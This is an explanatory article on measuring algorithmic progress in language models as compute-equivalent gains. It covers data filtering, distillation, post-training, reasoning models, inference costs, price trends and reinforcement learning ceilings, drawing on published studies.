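He guesses that, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning method's efficiency has grown by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate combines a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and 2 for everything the study missed. He stresses that he is not an expert and wrote the post quickly.

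The total also excludes gains from better data, although on a naive reading, the experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) suggest that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that a gain of 2 is also too low for mixture-of-experts. The commenter reads another study's curves as showing a gain of 3 when a model activates one expert in 8 and 6 when it activates one in 32. These models need 3 and 6 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model to use their compute well, so comparing the two designs at the same ratio understates the gain. This supports the general conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes matter most. If mixture-of-experts counts as a third such change, with a gain of 7, the share of the logarithm due to these changes rises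 from 88% to about 97%.

Others in the discussion point out that two changes are a very small sample. One of them expects software improvements to have little effect without growth in compute, because all but those two have been small. Another concludes instead that nobody can tell what a third such change would do. Two cases are too few to show how often such changes occur or how large the next one will be.

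### What a report of a gain should state

Readers need certain details to interpret a reported compute-equivalent gain. The right-hand column lists these details for the Transformer's extrapolated gain over the LSTM.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The reference algorithm, including how it divides compute | LSTM with one layer and no dropout, trained on 40 tokens per parameter |
| The compute level, and which algorithm uses that compute | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, used by the Transformer |
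| The performance measure | Loss on C4 web text, with an assumed floor of 1.9 |
| How carefully each method was tuned | Learning rate searched for both; the LSTM's other settings mostly from a 2017 recipe |
| The range tested | 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP for the LSTM and 2 × 10¹⁷ for the Transformer |

A report of a yearly rate should also give the start and end dates and the growth in training compute between them. If the gain is extrapolated, the report should show how it changes when the curves' exponents vary while the curves stay anchored inside the tested range.

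## Data quality, distillation and the choice of performance measure

A compute-equivalent gain includes the effect of better training data unless the experimenter uses the same training text for both methods. The 6ND formula includes the number of tokens a model processes but not how much it learns from each one. Replacing a page of spam with a page from a textbook therefore leaves training compute unchanged, and any improvement counts as algorithmic progress.

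Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate causes, and that data accounts for much of what they now credit to algorithms. He mainly compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better despite a practically identical architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little quality filtering. Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, written to develop the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge compares this improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations. He expects Llama 2 to know more about topics that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

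The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge says he is fairly sure of his claim from experience but offers no detailed evidence. He proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute each time, to see where the improvement comes from. This test needs a measure of performance that is fair to both datasets.

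### Measuring performance when the data changes

Training loss is not a fair measure, because it depends on how predictable the text is. A model trained only on weather bulletins would have a very low loss but be of little use. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, makes this point and adds that each dataset has its own scaling exponent and loss floor. The floor therefore no longer cancels out when one converts a difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain.

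One alternative is to measure every model's loss on the same text, which none of them saw in training. This makes the losses comparable, but gives an advantage to models trained on data that resembles the test text. Byrnes also expects better training data to lower the loss on a fixed text only slightly, with its benefits appearing mainly in benchmarks and practical use. Most comparisons of datasets therefore rely on benchmarks.

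The result then depends on which benchmark the researchers choose, and Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that the choice of metric matters too. Loss has fallen fairly steadily, while the length of text that models can handle grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply after FlashAttention was introduced. Someone who tracked text length would conclude that progress had suddenly accelerated, although loss shows no such jump and FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain is only about 1.

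The Apple researchers measured how much the gain from one dataset varies between benchmarks. Their method ranks web documents by their similarity to the practice questions that come with a benchmark, then keeps the top 10% of the text. They trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, fitted curves that predict benchmark accuracy from model size and training data, and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the selected text gave a gain of 4.7 over the full pool of documents. The gain was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

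They also selected text for one benchmark at a time. The table shows the percentage accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models on three of the ten benchmarks. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| Benchmark used to select the text | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 |
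| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 |
| All ten together | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 |

All these models have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of compute. The model trained on text selected for HellaSwag scored highest on that benchmark but barely better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers.

Selecting text for all ten benchmarks avoids such extremes but still favours those ten. The selected text gave a gain of 1.8 over an ordinary quality filter on the ten benchmarks. On 39 other benchmarks, the larger models trained on this text averaged 44.2, while those trained with the ordinary filter averaged 46.3, so the gain on that broader measure is below 1.

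Developers who tune their models to well-known benchmarks can inflate estimates of yearly progress in the same way. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho guesses that this should make us only slightly more doubtful of fast progress, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. He can't quantify this, however.

### Recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han ran an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from crawls of the whole web, filtered with a classifier trained to predict which documents improve a model.

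They trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination of recipe and dataset, they searched for the split of compute between parameters and tokens that minimized loss on held-out text from that dataset. All models used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. They measured performance on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They report gains as compute savings, dividing the budget of the older recipe or dataset by the smallest budget with which the newer one reached the same score.

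| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
| Dataset | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15 |

Patel and Han report that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about twice as much, or roughly two thirds of the total.

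The two gains in the table would multiply to about 44 if they were independent, but the table's yearly rate for both together compounds to only about 15. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the effects as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of 49 models, one for each combination of recipe and dataset, all trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in the models' scores.

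When the effects of two improvements on a test score add up, their compute-equivalent gains do not necessarily multiply. Suppose the old recipe and dataset score 40 with 64 units of compute, 36 with 16 units and 32 with 8 units. A new recipe and a new dataset each add 4 points at every budget. Either one alone reaches 40 with 16 units, a gain of 4. Together they add 8 points and reach 40 with 8 units, so their joint gain is 8, not 4 × 4 = 16. The gains would multiply if the score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but in this example each halving of compute lowers the score more at small budgets.

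A bend in the curve is probably not the whole explanation. For effects of constant size to turn 44 into 15, the old combination would have to lose as many points when its budget fell from a twelfth to a fifteenth as it lost when the budget first fell to less than a third. It seems more likely that newer recipes help less in very small runs, or less with good data. The joint gain compares a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP with one of about 7 × 10¹⁷, and any improvement that needs scale would be weaker in the smaller run. The 88% doesn't rule this out, because it describes the average fit over 49 combinations, each trained only once, while the joint gain depends on the newest recipe with the newest dataset.

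Patel and Han warn that the experiment was very small, with its largest run using about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. A compute-optimal run of that size needs roughly 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has that many, so the newer datasets gain nothing from being much larger. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of better-chosen text but not of more text. The newer datasets are also mostly selections from the same web crawls, and Patel and Han tested neither synthetic text nor new writing by human experts.

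The choice of benchmarks affects the results. The Pile, which includes computer code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han find this unsurprising, because OLMES tests ordinary English prose. They expect coding or problem-solving benchmarks to give very different numbers.

They tuned only the learning rate thoroughly, so they consider the gains from recipes less certain than the stated ranges suggest. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left the output layer's operations out of their compute counts. These operations make up a larger share of compute in small runs, so omitting them overstates the gains. By a rough calculation with GPT-2's layer sizes and 20 tokens per parameter, counting them would lower the gain of 12.0 to about 10.

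Patel and Han think the main contribution of research on models was to make very large runs possible, which a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure, so they don't conclude that this research mattered little.

### How the benefit of filtering changes with scale

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared datasets at a larger scale by fixing the training recipe and changing only the data. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 experiments on models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The most effective step was filtering with a simple classifier trained to recognise text that resembles either answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15 or 20%. Human judgements of quality helped little in finding good training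 text.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of this text scored 50.8% on MMLU, five points more than Llama 2 7B, which had used seven times the compute. A longer training run, with code and mathematics added to the data, came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Average over 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 34.1 |
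| Filtered text, short run | 0.28 trillion | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| Filtered text, long run | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 45.4 |

In the last column, 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect score. The ratios of 7 and 6.6 only approximate compute-equivalent gains, because the scores don't match exactly. The short run scores higher than Llama 2 on MMLU but lower on the broader average, and the long run scores slightly lower than Llama 3 on both. The Llama models also trained on far more tokens per parameter, about 1,900 for Llama 3, so their last trillions of tokens probably added little. With compute divided better between model size and tokens, a model trained on the older data would have needed less compute to reach the same scores.

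The Apple study allows a comparison between compute-optimal models. Its selected text had a gain of 4.7 over one pool and 1.8 over the same pool after the DataComp-LM filter, so the filter itself had a gain of about 2.6. But earlier filters had already removed about nine tenths of the raw web text to produce that pool.

Li and colleagues found that datasets rank in much the same order at different scales. The correlation with results at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 for their smallest models and 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. Small experiments can therefore identify good datasets within this range, though the size of the gain may still change with scale.

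Filtering has a drawback that small experiments don't reveal. It discards most of the text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to train on the remainder repeatedly, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this effect in models that learn from images and captions. A filter that kept 10% of the examples helped at low compute, but it helped less as compute grew and eventually hurt performance. The Apple researchers found that the best share of text to keep rises with compute even without repetition, from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³.

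Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether one should eventually stop filtering data. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and about half of it. Then they trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful or as the compute budget allowed. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. For a model with 15 million parameters, there was no sign that the unfiltered text would ever give better results than four of the five filtered versions.

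The experimenters measured loss on three other collections of text, which makes the losses comparable. Two of these consist of educational web pages and artificially generated texts, which should favour filtered training data if anything. Large models could even learn from text that seems worthless. A model with 330 million parameters performed better after long training when the experimenters added twice the original sample's amount of text from documents with their words shuffled. A model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about France and Paris that the two words are related.

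The compute-equivalent gain of a filter therefore starts above 1, falls to 1 where the curves cross, and may then become undefined, because a model trained on a small filtered dataset can stop improving before it reaches the loss of a model trained on the unfiltered data. The crossing point depends on how much text there is. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using no filter would beat RefinedWeb, a common set of simple rules, at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest current pretraining runs. The estimate covers only dense Transformers and extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, at least 24,000 times smaller than the full pool. They expect filtering to remain important as long as compute is scarce, but their result suggests that a gain of 12 from better data in a tiny model overstates the gain from the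 same data in frontier models.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Besides filtering text that people have already written, developers can train a weaker model on material produced by a stronger one, as they do in distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, its larger teacher model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

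At first sight this is a gain of about 33. But the calculation leaves out the compute that went into training the teacher, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist. If n student models share the cost of one teacher, the gain is

$$G = \frac{C'}{C_s + C_t/n}$$

where C′ is the compute that ordinary training would need to match the student, C_s is the compute used to train the student, and C_t is the compute used to train the teacher. Let BERT's training compute be 100 units and DistilBERT's 3, and suppose that matching DistilBERT by ordinary training would take the full 100.

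| Students sharing the teacher | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 25 |
| Teacher's compute ignored | 33 |

Even these figures are somewhat too high, since reaching 97% of BERT's capabilities would take less compute than training BERT did. The formula also omits the teacher's compute during distillation. For every token, a teacher with N_t parameters performs about 2N_t operations to produce its output, while training a student with N_s parameters takes 6N_s. A teacher ten times as large as its student therefore uses more than three times as much compute as the student's training, unless the developer stores the teacher's output and reuses it.

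Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A company that has already trained a large model for other reasons needs additional training compute only for the student, and a competitor who can query that model doesn't have to train it either. The student's compute alone is therefore the right figure for catching up with the frontier, but not for advancing it. These two cases can overlap, however. In the same newsletter, Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

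*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that the gain also depends on scale. Distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher is large and well trained. With any given teacher, the gain from distillation falls below 1 once the student has enough compute or data for ordinary training to do better.

The same accounting problem arises with synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated for training. If a stronger model wrote the text, the new model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to produce it. Some synthetic data only rewrites existing material. Nemotron-CC, one of the two pools in the Apple study, includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased web text out of 6.3 trillion. Without further selection, a model trained on it averaged 64.9 on the ten benchmarks, against 63.3 for the other pool. Rephrasing alone can't be credited with the difference, because Nemotron-CC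 had also been deduplicated more thoroughly.

Synthetic data makes it harder to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that gains from synthetic data should count as algorithmic. The commenter cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely from games against itself, so its training data improved only because its algorithm did.

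Distillation probably explains only part of the measured progress, because Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of about 6× a year already excludes known distilled models.

### What the headline rates combine

Byrnes argues that three well-known figures are for different things, although they seem to confirm one another. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. A study of the price of using openly available models attributed a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. The corresponding halving times are all between six and eight months.

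Ho and colleagues estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from loss on fixed test texts, so better data should contribute little to their estimate. Byrnes attributes most of that rate to the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales.

Amodei's "compute multipliers" seem to include ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce its hardware utilization from 60% to 40% of peak speed. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms would count it twice, because the company's growth in training compute already includes it. Byrnes says he isn't sure what Amodei meant.

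Byrnes attributes the falling price of using models to distillation. One commenter objected that distillation should lower the price only once, because small and large models improve at the same pace afterwards. Byrnes replied that a better teacher allows a smaller student to reach the same score, so the price of a fixed level of quality keeps falling as the teachers improve. This could happen even if the largest models did not become more efficient to train.

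Comparisons between published models often can't show whether a gain came from data or methods. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reaches a given score on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 need, although its published description contains no obvious innovation that would explain this. Byrnes noted that Gopher's training data included 4 million books, about 20 times as much book text as the other two had. He thinks better tuning or unpublished methods could explain the gap equally well.

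As a check on his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a 2026 program that trains a model to match GPT-2's benchmark performance for \$73. Training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests the following breakdown of the difference.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Faster execution of the same operations | 2.5 |
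| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they are a consistency check and not a measurement. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, and together they give a compute-equivalent gain of 40 over seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. This rate is close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured and well below the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Patel and Han attribute their lower figure partly to working at small scale, where improvements that help mainly large models or long texts have little effect.

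## Applying the measure to post-training and reasoning

Post-training is everything developers do to make a model more useful after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Davidson and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include techniques that involve no training, such as putting a few solved examples in the prompt. They sort them into five groups: tools such as a calculator or a web browser; prompting; scaffolding (programs that divide a task among several copies of a model); ways of choosing between candidate answers; and better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small specialised dataset.

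Most of these techniques improve performance on some tasks and have no effect on others, so researchers test them on different benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues therefore needed a common unit to compare them.

### Gains taken from published results

Davidson and colleagues estimated each technique's gain from one published paper, without running their own experiments, and usually got only a lower bound. One example is Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters that can call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which had used 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translator. Its gain therefore ranges from 1 to over 20, depending on the task.

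| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
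| LATS, an agent that tests and revises its own work | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | 80 |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on three benchmarks, none on many others | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But the estimates vary greatly with the models used. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for chain of thought with a different family of models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. They say the gains were smaller because fewer of these tasks were mathematical and the new models had probably made better use of their training compute.

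Fitted curves gave even less stable results. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers with the formulas left intact. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and calculated that Minerva's gain was 1,700 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 5 on an easier one. On the hard benchmark, the gain rose to 1.2 million when the model also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, and their summary gives a lower bound of 67 instead of 1,700.

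### Why 3,900 is not a gain in general capability

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after two further stages of training. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions. It then trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers that scored highly on the second. Davidson and colleagues measured the gains by how often human judges preferred the model's answers. The first stage improved the results more than training with 30 times the compute would have, and the second more than training with 130 times the compute would have. They multiplied these figures to get a combined lower bound of 3,900.

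The product of 3,900 refers to a model that nobody had trained. All sizes of GPT-3 learned from the same amount of text, so 3,900 times the compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter version would mean about 5 trillion parameters. The calculation assumes that the 30-fold gain from the first stage would still apply at larger sizes. A footnote in the paper gives a different product, 4 × 130 = 520.

The estimated gain depends more on the choice of test than on the arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues call this measure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning had trained the model to satisfy human preferences. On three other benchmarks, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the full-size GPT-3, a compute-equivalent gain of over 130. On many others there was little or no improvement.

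The gain of 3,900 probably overstates the improvement in general capability, because the baseline's curve on this test is nearly flat. A pretrained model tends to continue a prompt as if it were any other text, and more pretraining does little to make it treat the prompt as a request. If 3,900 were a gain in general capability, the full-size InstructGPT would match a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 60 times the compute Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was clearly more capable than InstructGPT.

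*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts this kind of training among the changes that one can't really quantify as efficiency. That seems right for following instructions but too strict for summarising, where a small model matched a large one using less than a hundredth of the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues discuss several limitations of their estimates besides poorly divided compute and gains that vary with scale. In two of their 13 estimates, the models with and without the technique came from different families, so other differences between the models could have affected the result. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks and comparisons that make their technique look good.

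They conclude that individual estimates can be noisy but are informative together. Combining many estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the upward bias that selective publication gives all of them. Nobody knows how much using lower bounds offsets that bias.

### Reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

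The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and with other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude. The gains ranged from 1 to 100 and centred on about 10. They suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. But the Transformer's gain depends on scale, and estimates range from about 7 in small experiments to over a thousand in extrapolations, so the comparison holds only for the lower estimates.

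They point out several weaknesses in their method:

- The fit credits compute with the effect of better pretraining methods, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too low.
- The pairs of models are partly guesses. OpenAI's o3 may derive from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training.
- The calculation leaves out the compute for the reasoning training. Ho and Berg think this added less than 20%, so counting it would lower a gain of 9 to no less than 7.5.
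- There may not be enough text to pretrain a model with many times the compute of today's largest, so a very large gain can refer to a model that nobody could build.

Reasoning also helps more with some tasks than others. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply to such tasks, so benchmarks probably overstate how widely reasoning helps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, the analysis had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML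 V2, so it could have missed a change there.

### Counting the compute spent on answers

A reasoning model does better partly because it generates more text before answering, and this takes compute every time someone uses it. A compute-equivalent gain based on training compute leaves that cost out. Let n be the number of answers the model gives over its lifetime. Let q be the compute per answer of the improved model, and q′ that of a larger model that matches it without the improvement. The gain in total compute is then

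$$G_{\text{total}} = \frac{C' + n\,q'}{C + n\,q}$$

where C and C′ are the two models' training compute. With no answers, this is the usual gain of C′/C. With very many answers it approaches q′/q, which can be far below 1.

One example in Davidson and colleagues' survey is AlphaCode, a programming system that writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few of the best. A model with 284 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat one with 8.7 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger model had used about 108 times as much training compute, so writing 1,000 times as many candidates gives a compute-equivalent gain of over 100. But the smaller model uses about 33 times as much compute on each problem. The table is based on the assumptions that each candidate is 300 tokens long, that each token takes two operations per parameter, and that the two systems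 perform equally well.

| Problems attempted | Gain in total compute |
|---|---|
| None (training only) | 108 |
| 10,000 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 0.4 |
| 10 million | 0.07 |

The two systems use the same total compute at about 390,000 problems. A laboratory that wants to solve a few hard problems saves much compute by training the small model, while a company with millions of users would do better to train the large one.

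Token counts for Claude give a rough estimate of how much extra compute a reasoning model uses per answer. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, making the total 20 to 60 times as many. Suppose the gain in training compute is 10. A version of the older model trained with ten times the compute, divided optimally between parameters and data, would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token would take about 3.2 times as much compute. The reasoning model would then use roughly 6 to 19 times as much compute per answer as this larger model. After enough answers, the extra compute would exceed the compute saved in training.

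Much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement remains when extended thinking is off. Epoch AI divided the model's gain with extended thinking by its gain without it, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3. With extended thinking off, the model writes only 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so compute per answer increases much less than with it on.

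The gain also rises with the amount of thinking allowed, so a single figure for a reasoning model means little without the token limit.

### The price of a fixed capability

Another way to measure progress is to track the price of reaching a fixed score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. The result includes the cost of long reasoning, which the price per token alone does not reflect. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they measured how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

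| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

The estimate of gains from better methods uses open models, which leave less room for profit margins because anyone can run them. After removing the fall in hardware costs of about 30% a year, prices fell by a factor of about 3 a year. This estimate depends on the choice of models. Across all the open models, including those already surpassed by cheaper or better ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year before the hardware correction, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall.

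The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI, for example, spent about \$3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to measure how much progress came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly improvement roughly halved when they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. The same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set record scores, but seven models are too few to separate two trends that rise together.

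The price of using a model complements a compute-equivalent gain but can't replace it. The price includes the compute used to run the model but not the compute used to train it, and it also reflects competition and discounts. Prices show who can afford a capability today, but not how much compute it would take to train a more capable model.

### Reinforcement learning with different ceilings

Improvements in reinforcement learning raise a further problem, because the methods being compared can level off at different scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on the question. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and training made the correct answers more likely. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000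 problems kept out of training, and fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the share of correct answers after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes mainly made the model approach its ceiling faster. In one set-up, some chips keep generating answers while others update the model, which reduces idle time. This set-up reached nearly the same ceiling as the usual one with less compute. If two methods differ only in C_mid, the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of their C_mid values at every score, just as parallel curves give a constant gain in pretraining. However, Khatri and colleagues measured compute in hours of chip time, so a saving from reduced idle time would mostly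 disappear if compute were counted in operations.

Other changes raised the ceiling on the score. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which disrupts training. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The fitted curve for the old method never reaches 0.55, however much compute is used, so there is no finite compute-equivalent gain at that score.

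The gain is unreliable even below the old ceiling. The next table uses the two ceilings from this experiment and assumes that both methods start at 0.20 and have a B of 2 and the same C_mid.

| Share of correct answers to match | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.51 | 3.2 |
| 0.519 | 9.5 |
| 0.53 | none exists |

Between the fourth and fifth rows, the score rises by less than one percentage point, but the gain triples. Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times and estimated a margin of error of ±0.02 for a ceiling. Within that margin, if the old ceiling were 0.54 instead of 0.52, the gain at a score of 0.50 would be 1.7, and if it were 0.50, no finite gain would exist. It is more informative to report the ceilings separately and give a gain only for scores well below both.

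Whether a change raises the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time. Most of these variants reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even removing the more precise numbers made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though they helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model.

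Small experiments can also make the worse method look better. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues could predict such reversals for stable recipes by fitting the curve to the first half of a run. In their largest test, they correctly predicted the result after 100,000 hours of chip time from the first 50,000. That extrapolates over only a doubling of compute, far less than is common in pretraining.

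A saving in reinforcement learning may also be small compared with the total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Halving the reinforcement learning compute would have saved less than 2% of the total. The share has grown since then, and they cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3. A large saving in reinforcement learning can also be outweighed by extra compute in pretraining. Their mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute, but this comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain each model.

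In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both stages together. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They don't report compute-equivalent gains, but their results show that the gain from more efficient reinforcement learning would depend on the total compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Halving the compute needed for reinforcement learning would therefore save 2.5% of the total at the low end and 16% at the high end.

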